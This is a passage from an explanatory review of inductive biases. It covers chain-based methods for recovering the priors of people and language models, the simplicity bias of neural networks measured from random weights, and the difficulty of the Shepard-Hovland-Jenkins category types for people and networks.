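The original argument for this rule assumed that people match probabilities. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, show that the rule can also hold for people who always choose the option that seems best, as long as their judgments contain random noise of a suitable form. The chain then converges to a distribution proportional to π raised to a power γ, which is larger when there is less noise. With γ = 2, the colour that is three times as probable is chosen 90% of the time. Maximizing therefore distorts the result less here than in iterated learning, but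 an experimenter who does not know γ cannot tell a sharply defined category from very consistent judgments.

Binary choices carry little information, and the size of the variations is hard to get right. Small variations explore the range of stimuli slowly, while large ones make it hard to locate the best examples precisely. In Gibbs Sampling with People, the participant instead moves a slider that changes one feature of the stimulus while the others stay fixed. For a colour, one person might adjust the hue until it best matches "lavender", the next the saturation and the next the lightness, before the cycle starts again. With the same kind of noisy judgment, the probability of choosing slider position i is

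exp(γu_i) / Σ exp(γu_j)

where u_i is how well that position fits the word and the sum runs over all positions. Adjusting one feature at a time given the others is again a Gibbs sampler. If u is the logarithm of π, the chain converges to the same distribution as the method with two choices.

Harrison and colleagues compared the methods on the colours of eight words, including "chocolate", "eggshell" and "sunset". Each method used five chains of 30 steps per word, with 422 participants in all. Another 322 people rated how well the resulting colours matched the words. The slider method produced well-matched colours sooner, and its colours received higher ratings, even after the researchers allowed for its longer trials and tried different sizes of variation for the two-choice method. Ratings rose further when ten people adjusted the same slider and the researchers passed on their average.

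However, a method can get high ratings without recovering the distribution accurately. A method that returned only the most typical lavender would be rated highly but would miss the range of colours that people accept. Averaging ten responses pushes the chain in that direction because it removes noise, which has the same effect as increasing γ. Averaging is therefore useful for finding the best example of a category, but it is a poor way to measure how widely the category extends.

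Gibbs Sampling with People is usually the better method when a few adjustable features describe the stimuli well and the experimenter can generate a stimulus for every slider position. Harrison and colleagues used it to explore emotional speech with seven such features, including pitch and duration. Markov chain Monte Carlo with People needs only a way to generate variations and someone who can compare two stimuli, so it also suits stimuli that have no natural sliders. Its original form works only for categories, but the version with noisy judgments extends it to qualities such as pleasantness.

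### Short chains, different priors and wrong likelihoods

All these methods give misleading results if the chains are too short. The example with hypotheses A and B converged within three steps because a single datum was weak evidence about which hypothesis produced it. If the datum were a 1 with probability 0.99 under A and 0.01 under B, learners would nearly always recover the previous learner's hypothesis. A chain that started at B would have only a 37% chance of being at A after ten learners, and it would take about 70 learners for that chance to come within one percentage point of the prior. Giving people fewer or noisier data speeds up convergence. Starting chains from different places helps to detect the problem, because chains whose results still depend on where they started have not converged.

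People with different priors cause a more subtle error, since a mixed chain need not end at the average of their priors. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports that when Navarro and colleagues mixed learners with different biases in one chain, the stronger biases prevailed. The two-hypothesis example shows how this can happen. Suppose half the learners have a prior of 0.99 on A and the other half 0.3, for an average of 0.645. If each datum points to the correct hypothesis 95% of the time and the two kinds of learner appear in random order, about 85% of learners hold A in the long run. Learners with the weaker prior mostly choose the hypothesis the data favor, while the others move the chain to A and keep it there. One solution is to have a single person complete each chain, as Harrison and colleagues did for emotional speech, although that person may remember earlier trials.

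The last problem is a mismatch between how the experimenter produces the data and how people think the data arise. In the baking example, the experimenter picks a moment at random from the whole baking time. A cake that takes 30 minutes is then twice as likely as one that takes 60 to yield any particular moment in the first half-hour. Suppose participants believe the two baking times are equally common, but think a given moment is equally likely under any baking time longer than it. Their chain settles with 60 minutes chosen two-thirds of the time, although the prior is one-half. In general, this mistake makes the estimate proportional to the prior times the baking time, so long times look more common than people believe them to be. Running the chain for longer does not help, because it has converged to the wrong distribution. The experimenter has to tell participants how the moment was chosen,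 or test separately what they assume about it.

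## Recovering the priors of language models from chains

A language model can take the place of the people in a chain. Zhu and Griffiths call this iterated in-context learning, because each answer determines the data in the next prompt. As with people, the chain should converge to the model's prior if the model samples its answers from a posterior distribution.

To recover GPT-4's expectations about lifespans, the researchers told it a man's current age and asked what age he might reach. As in the human chains about baking times, a program then drew the age for the next question at random, this time between 1 and GPT-4's answer. They ran 100 chains of 12 questions at a temperature of 1, so each token was drawn with the probability the model had assigned to it.

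They judged convergence with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the numbers in one set tend to be higher than those in another. By this test, the lifespan chains converged after 2 questions and the chains about film takings after 11. But the test can miss a change in the spread of the answers. For coin flips, it indicated convergence at the first question, although the answers kept drifting from the middle of the range towards both ends.

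### GPT-4's expectations about causes, coins and everyday quantities

In the causal task, GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 had one with it. From its answers the researchers calculated the strength of the background causes, w₀, and of the protein, w₁. If either can switch the gene on independently, the probability that a gene exposed to the protein is active is

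1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

With strengths of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the probability is 0.79. The program used the formula to generate the counts for the next prompt. In a second version, the protein could only switch the gene off, and the probability was w₀(1 − w₁).

To check the recovered prior, Zhu and Griffiths collected new judgments from GPT-4 with 8, 16 or 32 fragments in each group. They compared these judgments with the predictions of Bayesian models that used the recovered prior, a uniform prior or a "sparse and strong" prior. The uniform prior treats all strengths as equally likely. The "sparse and strong" prior, which earlier researchers had proposed for people, favours a few powerful causes.

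| Fit to GPT-4's judgments | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Recovered prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, protein switches gene on | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Correlation, protein switches gene off | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Root-mean-square error, on | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Root-mean-square error, off | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The recovered prior has the highest correlations, but its correlation is only 0.01 higher than the uniform prior's in the first version, and its error is slightly larger in the second. This is fairly weak confirmation, especially since the recovered prior came from GPT-4's own answers to the same kind of question.

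Zhu and Griffiths also concluded that GPT-4's priors about causes closely resembled those that chains of people had produced. They compared the two by eye, both here and for coins and everyday quantities, because the human results were available only as published figures. In the coin task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100. Its answers ended up mostly near 0 or 100, forming a U shape like the distributions from people. For everyday quantities such as baking times and the lengths of poems, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's, but the overall shapes of the distributions sometimes differed. The largest difference was for the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate and GPT-4 predicted more accurately.

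### Sentences from BERT and colours from GPT-4

Researchers had already run chains with BERT, an older language model that learns to fill in hidden words. BERT gives a probability for each word in a sentence given the others, but not for the sentence as a whole, and its predictions may not be consistent with one another. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, recovered a distribution over whole sentences by repeatedly hiding a randomly chosen token and replacing it with a sample from BERT's predictions. The random order matters because different fixed orders can lead to different distributions. Chains could get stuck on phrases such as "Papua New Guinea", in which each word makes the others nearly certain, so the researchers occasionally restarted the chains.

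The frequency ranks of words in 5,000 of the resulting sentences had a correlation of 0.75 with those in BERT's training text, although BERT produced slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions. About 1,000 people rated sentences for naturalness on a scale from 0 to 100. Short sentences from BERT scored about 10 points below sentences from Wikipedia, and long ones did worse. Some of the odd sentences, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters," were grammatical but made no sense. These ratings show where BERT's sentences depart from what people find natural, but they do not measure a human prior over sentences.

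Colours allowed a numerical comparison between GPT-4 and people. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) tried four ways to find out which colours GPT-4 associated with six words, including "lemon" and "lavender". They asked it for a colour code directly, asked it whether random colours matched the word, had it make a chain of choices between two colours, and had it fill in one missing number of a colour code at a time. The human data came from Harrison and colleagues' slider experiments.

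The chain of two-way choices came closest to the human data for four of the six words. Its distances from that data still ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Some of this gap may come from the measurement. The researchers divided the colours into 1,800 bins and had only 500 samples from each chain, so even two samples from the same distribution could overlap poorly. The human data were also averaged over several people's slider settings at each step, which narrows the distribution. The study therefore supports using chains rather than direct questions, but provides little evidence that GPT-4 and people associate the same range of colours with a word.

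### When a model does not sample

All of these chains depend on the model sampling its answers. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that the coin task could produce a U-shaped distribution even if the model had no prior. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it sees. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 70 heads in 100, and the program then simulates 10 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The count drifts at random from one prompt to the next until it reaches 0 or 10. The model then predicts 0 or 100 heads, respectively, and the count never changes again.

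On average the count does not change from one step to the next, so a chain that starts at 7 heads has a 70% chance of ending at all heads. If the starting values are balanced around one half, as they were in the GPT-4 experiment, half the chains end at all heads and half at all tails. A researcher could easily mistake this for a belief that most coins are heavily biased. The same argument applies to people who just repeat the proportion they saw.

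Cui and Yu tested whether chains started from different values end in the same distribution. GPT-4o mini failed, and its results closely followed the predictions for a model that repeats the proportion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed, but none produced a U-shape. The two Claude models' answers centred on one half, while Llama's were mostly low. GPT-4o's chains ended near all heads wherever they started, because the model avoided predicting zero heads and the chains could get stuck only at the other end. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its U-shape could be either a prior or an effect of the procedure.

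All the models passed in the lifespan task. That rules out a model that repeats the number it sees, but it doesn't prove that the models sample. A model that always gave the same prediction for a 40-year-old would pass too, because the chain would still vary as the program chose each new age at random. Asking a model the same question many times would show how much its answers vary.

The same problem affects a newer study, *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026), which tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Yan, Zhu and Zhu used a game in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. A model saw the results of five such exchanges and predicted what fraction the next player would return. That prediction set the return rate for the next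 five exchanges. They ran 270 chains per model from nine starting values, and the chains converged, usually within 20 steps.

In a meta-analysis of games between people, players returned 37% on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. GPT-4.1's prior came closest to this distribution, with a divergence of 0.13, where 0 would be a perfect match. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns than people gave. The human data are an imperfect standard for a prior because they show what players did, not what they expected others to do.

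The prompt also asked for a single prediction, so a model might respond with its best guess. Suppose a model's prior exactly matched the human distribution and it always answered with the mean of its posterior. With the amounts of money used in this study, its chains would have the same average as the human distribution, but their standard deviation would be about 8 percentage points instead of 11. If both are beta distributions, the divergence between them would be about 0.13, the same as GPT-4.1's. A divergence of that size could therefore occur even when the priors match perfectly, so only the averages are safe to compare.

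Another difficulty is that the program simulating the players decided separately for each dollar whether to return it, while real players may prefer to return nothing or split the money equally. *PriorProbe* (2026), a study of how individuals interpret facial expressions, warns that this kind of mismatch can bias the recovered prior.

### Learning biases and training text

Even when a chain recovers a model's prior accurately, the prior may mostly reflect the model's training text. BERT's sentences resembled the text it was trained on, and a model trained on thousands of recipes should give accurate baking times for cakes. This learned information is part of the model's bias in a prompted task, but it does not show what an untrained network with the same architecture would be biased toward.

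Departures from the training text are more informative about a model's inductive biases. BERT's sentences were slightly simpler in structure than those in its training text, which could reflect a preference for simpler constructions. The coin results also differed between models whose training texts probably overlap a great deal, so facts in the text are unlikely to fully explain the distributions. To separate the effect of the text from that of the network's biases, one could train the same network on altered text, for instance with different baking times, and check whether the recovered distribution changes to match.

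Zhu and Griffiths suggest using a model's prior as a first guess at a human prior that nobody has measured. The pharaoh example shows the risk. GPT-4's prior reflected knowledge that most people lack, so researchers who had relied on it would have missed the human error.

Artificial languages reduce the influence of known facts because their words are new. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs. Every pair started with random words for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. In each round, one partner named a picture and the other had to pick it out from four. The model, Llama 3 70B, learned the words from its prompt, and its weights did not change.

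All three kinds of pair communicated successfully but developed different languages. In the final test, 84% of the labels from pairs of people were unique, compared with 62% from pairs of models, which also used longer words. The languages of mixed pairs were closer to those of human pairs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this as a sign that the model adapted to human preferences.

The comparison was not entirely fair, since the model had its vocabulary in the prompt while people had to remember theirs. Before the communication game, the model picked the right word 97% of the time and people 47%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also suggest that the instruction to communicate successfully may have been too weak to discourage the model from reusing words. Because the model always chose its most probable answer, the final languages indicate which words it favoured but not how strongly.

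### Chains that retrain the network

When each generation of a network trains on text from the previous one, rare words and events can gradually disappear, which is called model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) treat this as a form of iterated learning in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They had a language model write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process for ten generations. Every learner therefore started with the same bias, as the convergence proof requires. The proof also assumes that learners sample from a posterior, and training may not be equivalent to that.

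Compositionality, measured here as the tendency of sentences with similar meanings to have similar grammatical structures, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. This fits a theory developed for human languages, in which repeated learning makes a language more regular and only the need to communicate keeps it from becoming too simple to be useful. Keeping the 70% of passages with the best results on comprehension tests preserved compositionality, while keeping a random 70% did not.

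The initial rise could mean that the first generations removed irregularities from the text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started other chains from very regular artificial text. Compositionality still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. They also report that rare forms disappeared at rates very close to those in human data. But their settings for generating text favoured common words, so some of this loss probably came from generation and not from learning.

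Networks trained from scratch give more direct evidence about learning biases. *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), an early attempt, found that repeated learning made the networks' languages only modestly more compositional. Jarvis et al. (2024), in *A Linear Network Theory of Iterated Learning*, analysed linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Several such layers can compute only what a single layer can, so any advantage of depth must come from how the network learns.

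In their 2026 journal paper, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, Jarvis et al. derived equations for learning across generations and found that compositional structure took several generations to emerge and required network depth. In *AI Proves Language Evolves for Learnability*, a Neuroscience News article about the study, Jarvis explains that learners acquire broad regularities before exceptions, so the regular parts of a language survive being passed on while the irregular parts are forgotten. Jarvis et al. also found that a network needs an extremely large dataset before it ignores input features that do not generalize. These networks are therefore a poor model of how quickly children generalize, although they do show how a learning bias can make a language more regular.

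## Measuring how strongly networks prefer simple functions

For a small network, researchers can estimate the prior over functions without a chain. They set the weights at random many times, without training, and record which function the network computes each time. The share of draws that produce function f estimates P(f), its prior probability. Many weight settings can compute the same function, so P(f) may be very uneven across functions even if all the weights are drawn from one plain distribution.

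In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this preference in a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. The inputs and output are each 0 or 1. The hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The inputs can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

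Some of these functions came up again and again in ten billion draws. If all of them were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function even twice would be less than one in a billion billion. The r-th most frequent function had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which is about 1.1% for the most frequent one. Extending this curve to the last rank implies that P(f) varies by 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can confirm only the first ten or so. Drawing the weights from other distributions made very little difference.

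### Lempel-Ziv complexity and the bound on P(f)

To find out whether the common functions were simple, the researchers needed a measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, is the usual choice in theory, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. They used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. The 128 answers form a string of 0s and 1s, and an algorithm cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string. If there are N words reading forwards and N′ reading backwards, a string of length n has complexity

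K(f) = log₂(n) × (N + N′) / 2

except that a string of all 0s or all 1s gets log₂(n), which is 7 here. A function that copies the last input has the string 010101..., which splits into 0, 1 and a long remainder that repeats what came before. Its complexity is 7 × 3 = 21.

A result from algorithmic information theory then gives an upper bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, adding 10 to the complexity divides the bound by about a thousand. The sampled functions fitted this pattern, and every common function had low complexity. But a simple function can still be rare, because the bound only limits how probable a function can be. The theory implies that if some functions are much more probable than the rest, they will be simple, but it doesn't prove that a network favours any functions over others.

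### The perceptron theorem

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, proved that a bias exists in one very simple network. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. Theirs had no threshold term, which is a constant added to the sum. Let t be the number of input patterns, out of 2ⁿ, for which the perceptron outputs 1. If reversing the sign of any weight leaves the probability of the weights unchanged, then

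P(t) = 2⁻ⁿ for every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1

The value t = 2ⁿ is impossible because the all-zero pattern always gives a sum of zero and an output of 0.

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first, then their signs. Take three inputs and weights of size 1, 2 and 4. If all three weights are positive, the perceptron outputs 1 for every pattern except 000, so t = 7. If only the 4 is positive, it outputs 1 for the four patterns that include the third input, so t = 4. The eight combinations of signs give each value of t from 0 to 7 exactly once. The combinations are equally likely, so each value has probability 1/8. Mingard and colleagues show that the same is true for almost any choice of sizes.

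Sampling functions uniformly gives a very different distribution. This perceptron can compute 32 of the 256 functions of three inputs, based on a count of the possible sign and size patterns.

| Positive outputs (t) | Random perceptron | All 256 functions equally likely | The 32 computable functions equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
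| 3 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because it leaves out functions that the perceptron cannot compute, and it still shows the bias. The function that always answers 0 has a probability of 1/8, while six functions with four positive outputs have a combined probability of 1/8, or an average of 1/48 each. With seven inputs, the always-0 function has a probability of 1/128, compared with 1 in 2¹²⁸ under uniform sampling.

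The theorem concerns how unbalanced a function's answers are, which is different from how simple the function is. For example, a function that copies one input is very simple but perfectly balanced. In samples from a seven-input perceptron, the most common balanced functions were the seven that copy a single input, so the perceptron also has a bias towards simplicity that the theorem does not cover.

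Adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards unbalanced functions, and Mingard and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide layers. A large random threshold term has a similar effect. They found one exception, a perceptron that has no threshold term and takes inputs of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. It gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so exactly half its outputs are always positive. Adding more layers restores the usual bias.

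### From random weights to trained networks

P(f) describes a network before training. To connect it with a trained network, suppose that training continues until the network makes no errors on its training set S. For any function that fits S, Bayes' rule gives

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Functions that don't fit have a posterior of zero. If training arrives at each function with this probability, then P(f) fully describes the trained network's inductive bias.

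Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training their small network on 118 of the 128 patterns. How often the network arrived at each function closely matched an approximate Bayesian calculation. However, the match was much weaker when the calculation assumed a narrower spread of weights. They also had to use variants of the standard training procedure, because the standard one did not reach zero error. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) cites a later, larger comparison that found approximate agreement for several architectures and datasets.

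None of this showed that the simplicity bias causes good generalization, because researchers could not change the bias and observe the effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to change the bias by using networks with tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. When the random weights of a deep tanh network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The simplicity bias is weaker in this state, which is called the chaotic regime. In ReLU networks, the size of the weights barely affects the bias.

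Ten-layer networks were trained on 64 of the 128 patterns and tested on the other 64. Networks whose starting weights were large (a standard deviation of 8) generalized much worse on simple target functions than networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1. Both did badly on very complex targets.

This effect is surprisingly large, given that even with the larger weights the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. It arises because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two cancel, and every level of complexity is equally likely overall. With a slightly weaker bias, such as a probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K), functions with a complexity of 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as those with a complexity of 20. The measured distribution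 over complexity was nearly flat for the smaller weights and heavily tilted towards complex functions for the larger ones.

The researchers then multiplied this prior by a likelihood, the probability that a function fits the training examples. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all patterns fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on 10% of patterns, it has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. The product of the prior and the likelihood predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, for several targets and training-set sizes. This is the best evidence in the study, because the prior came from untrained networks and the likelihood did not depend on the network.

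On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), generalization also worsened as the weights grew, but the likelihood could not be calculated for problems this large. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), says the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions, a slightly stronger claim than a nearly flat distribution supports.

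Mingard, Rees and colleagues claim to address only why large networks generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others. Most comparisons with people involve networks that already generalize well, so a simplicity bias they all share cannot explain why one makes more human-like errors than another.

### Low frequencies and low sensitivity

Besides using Lempel-Ziv complexity, one can measure a function's simplicity by describing it as a sum of waves, much as a sound can be described as a sum of tones. Smooth functions consist mainly of low-frequency waves, while abrupt changes require high frequencies. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which ReLU networks learned low frequencies first, a tendency known as spectral bias. They also cite work in which very wide random networks favoured functions whose outputs stay the same when the input changes slightly.

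For functions of 0s and 1s, researchers can measure this robustness by changing one input at a time. The average sensitivity is the share of these changes that alter the answer, counted over every pattern and every input. With seven inputs, it is 1/7 for a function that copies one input and about 1/2 for a random function. It is 1 for parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is odd, because every change reverses the answer. Sensitivity is closely related to frequency, and parity is the highest-frequency function on these inputs.

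Valle Pérez and colleagues found that P(f) also fell as a measure based on sensitivity rose. The measures of complexity were correlated, but they can rank individual functions differently. Parity, for example, can be described in one short sentence but has the highest possible sensitivity. A network biased against sensitive functions would therefore have difficulty learning parity from examples.

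### Changing the activation function

A unit's activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, is the function it applies to its summed input. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, adjusted activation functions to look for tasks on which a preference for simple functions is harmful. They let the activation function take almost any shape by defining it with about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on examples held out from training. Each round used new starting weights so that the resulting function would work in other networks too.

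On four standard image-classification datasets, the learned activation functions were barely better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smoothed version of ReLU. But the learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy when the network had to give the category of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing from a list. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions, as measured by how much their output rose and fell along a straight path between two training examples.

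The researchers also tested 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, where a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which classify through a series of yes-or-no questions, but networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. A bias toward simple functions still worked better on some of these datasets, so the best bias depended on the data as well as on the type of task.

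A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to rely on a superficial cue, such as a background that happens to appear with one category. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that easy solutions to hard problems are therefore suspect and proposes a bias against them.

In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models. They trained more than 6,000 small transformers on seven datasets of ordinary text, code and mathematics questions. For each dataset, they learned two activation functions, one for the attention layers and one for the layers between them, and then trained new models with these functions fixed. Only 128 numbers passed from the first stage to the second.

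On all seven datasets, models with activation functions learned from the same dataset did better than standard transformers. Functions learned from mathematics did worse than the standard ones on text and code, while functions learned from text worked about as well as the standard ones on mathematics. The benefit depended on the structure of the data, since functions learned from scrambled text worked very poorly.

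The bias was present before training, as the work on random weights would suggest. When the researchers froze a four-layer model at its random starting weights and trained only its input and output layers, the learned functions raised accuracy on mathematics questions from 22.3% to 39.5%. With full training, they raised it only from 86.2% to 87.0%. The models had 40 million to 120 million weights, so the benefit could disappear in larger ones. Teney and colleagues add that most measures of complexity are too coarse to distinguish between architectures, such as a network with ReLU and one with GeLU.

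### Simplicity depends on the description language

Even when P(f) is measured precisely, whether it shows a preference for simple functions depends on how the functions are described. Lempel-Ziv complexity, for example, depends on the order in which the researcher lists the input patterns. The function that copies the last input looks very simple in numerical order, where it is 010101..., but would look almost random in a scrambled order. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the effect is negligible for simple orderings, but whether an ordering is simple also depends on the language used to describe it.

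Suppose, for example, that two learners see a small striped object called a "dax" and a small plain object that is not a dax. The first learner has basic terms for "large" and "striped", so its simplest hypothesis is that daxes are striped. The second also has "large", but instead of "striped" it has "blick", which applies to small striped objects and large plain ones. Its simplest hypothesis is that daxes are blicks, since it would have to describe "striped" as "blick if small, not blick if large". Both hypotheses fit the examples, and each is the shortest description its learner can give. But the first learner will call a large striped object a dax, while the second will call a large plain one a dax.

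In theory, translating from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can easily be larger than the differences in length between short concepts, so which concept is simpler can depend on the language. A network and a person could therefore both have a strong simplicity bias and still generalize differently. Testing whether the same functions are simple for both requires giving them the same concepts to learn and comparing which ones are hard for each. For people, the difficulty may depend on the length of a logical formula for the concept.

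## Comparing which concepts people and networks find hard to learn

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) compared concepts of equal size, so any difference in difficulty had to come from how the members were related. They used eight objects, one for each combination of three two-valued features such as shape, size and colour, and each concept contained four of them. There are 70 ways to choose the four, but many are the same problem with features or values swapped, which leaves six types. The table gives one example of each, with the two values of a feature written as 0 and 1.

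| Type | Objects in the category | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | First feature is 0 |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | First two features match |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | First feature is 0, but 011 and 101 swap places |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | At most one feature is 1 |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | First feature is 0, but 011 and 111 swap places |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | An even number of features are 1 |

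On each trial, a participant sees one object, assigns it to a category and learns whether the answer was right. In the classic order of difficulty, Type I is easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III to V at about the same level, and finally Type VI. Nosofsky and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1994 with 120 people, who each learned two of the six problems. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024) reproduces figures showing that mean error over 15 blocks of trials was 2.0% for Type I, 5.7% for Type II, 10.2% to 12.1% for Types III to V and 20.5% for Type VI.

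Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, describe a second order of difficulty: I, IV, III, V, II, VI. They call it the general order because it appears in more varied circumstances. Adults show the full order when the features are hard to separate, as with the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour. The evidence from other learners is partial. Four rhesus monkeys found Type II harder than Types III to V, and children aged three, five and eight, who attempted only Types I to IV, did worst on Type II. When adults can easily separate the features, they still seem to learn Type II faster than Types III to V only if the instructions encourage them to look for rules or attend to particular features.

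Type II changes position most between the two orders because its rule is an exclusive-or. An object is outside the category if exactly one of its first two features is 1, so neither feature helps on its own. Two of the three objects most similar to any object belong to the other category. This makes Type II hard for a learner that generalizes by overall similarity, but fairly easy for one that can ignore the third feature and combine the other two. But in Types III to V, a single feature correctly classifies six of the eight objects.

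The work on random networks also suggests that Type II should be hard for a network. Changing one feature of an object changes its category two-thirds of the time in Type II, compared with half the time in Types III and IV. A network biased against functions that are sensitive to such changes should therefore learn Types III and IV more easily than Type II.

### Short formulas and informative features

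In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, Feldman (2000) proposed that people find a concept hard when its shortest logical formula is long. His measure, Boolean complexity, counts the statements about single features in the shortest formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not". Type I needs one statement. Type II needs four, because the first two features must both be 0 or both be 1. Feldman's values for the six types are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the classic order of difficulty.

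However, his simplifying procedure did not always find the shortest formula. Type III also needs only four statements: the first and third features are both 0, or the second is 0 and the third is 1. Formula length alone therefore does not explain why people find Type II easier than Type III.

In *A rational analysis of rule-based concept learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) turned the preference for short formulas into a prior. Their Rational Rules model uses a grammar that builds each rule in steps, joining statements about features with "and" and joining the resulting groups with "or". Each step has a probability, so long rules usually have low priors. The likelihood allows for mislabelled examples, with each label wrong with probability

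e^(−b) / (1 + e^(−b))

which is about 27% when b is 1 and 5% when b is 3. The model then averages the predictions of all the rules, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

The model also gives higher probability to rules that reuse the same features, because the probability of mentioning each feature is not fixed in advance and each mention raises the estimate for that feature. If all settings of the grammar's probabilities are equally likely initially, the shortest rule for Type II is about a third more probable than the equally short rule for Type III.

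Pape and colleagues offer an explanation for both human orders. They measure how uncertain the category remains after a learner knows none, one, two or all three of an object's features, and add up the four values. The uncertainty, in bits, is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each category. For Type II, it is 1 bit with no features known and still 1 bit with one known. The right pair of features determines the category, so the total is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. A learner who picks features at random finds that pair one time in three, so the average uncertainty with two features known is 2/3 bit and the total is 1 + 1 + 2/3 + 0 = 2.67. The table gives both totals for all six types. The error rates for Rational Rules, with b at 3, come from *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024).

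| Type | Feldman's complexity | Rational Rules error | Uncertainty, best features | Uncertainty, average over features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| II | 4 | 17% | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| III | 6 | 24% | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| IV | 6 | 24% | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| V | 6 | 25% | 2.31 | 2.60 |
| VI | 10 | 48% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The best features give the classic order, and the average gives the general order. Adults who can easily separate the features may therefore differ from other learners in their ability to select the relevant ones.

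### Attention to features in ALCOVE

A standard network has no simple way to select features. It learns by backpropagation, which adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. Each hidden unit has its own weight for every feature, so the network has to learn to ignore an irrelevant feature separately in each unit. If the starting weights are small, the network behaves almost like a linear one at first and learns features that predict the category on their own. Such features correctly classify most examples in Types III to V, but Type II has none, so learning starts slowly.

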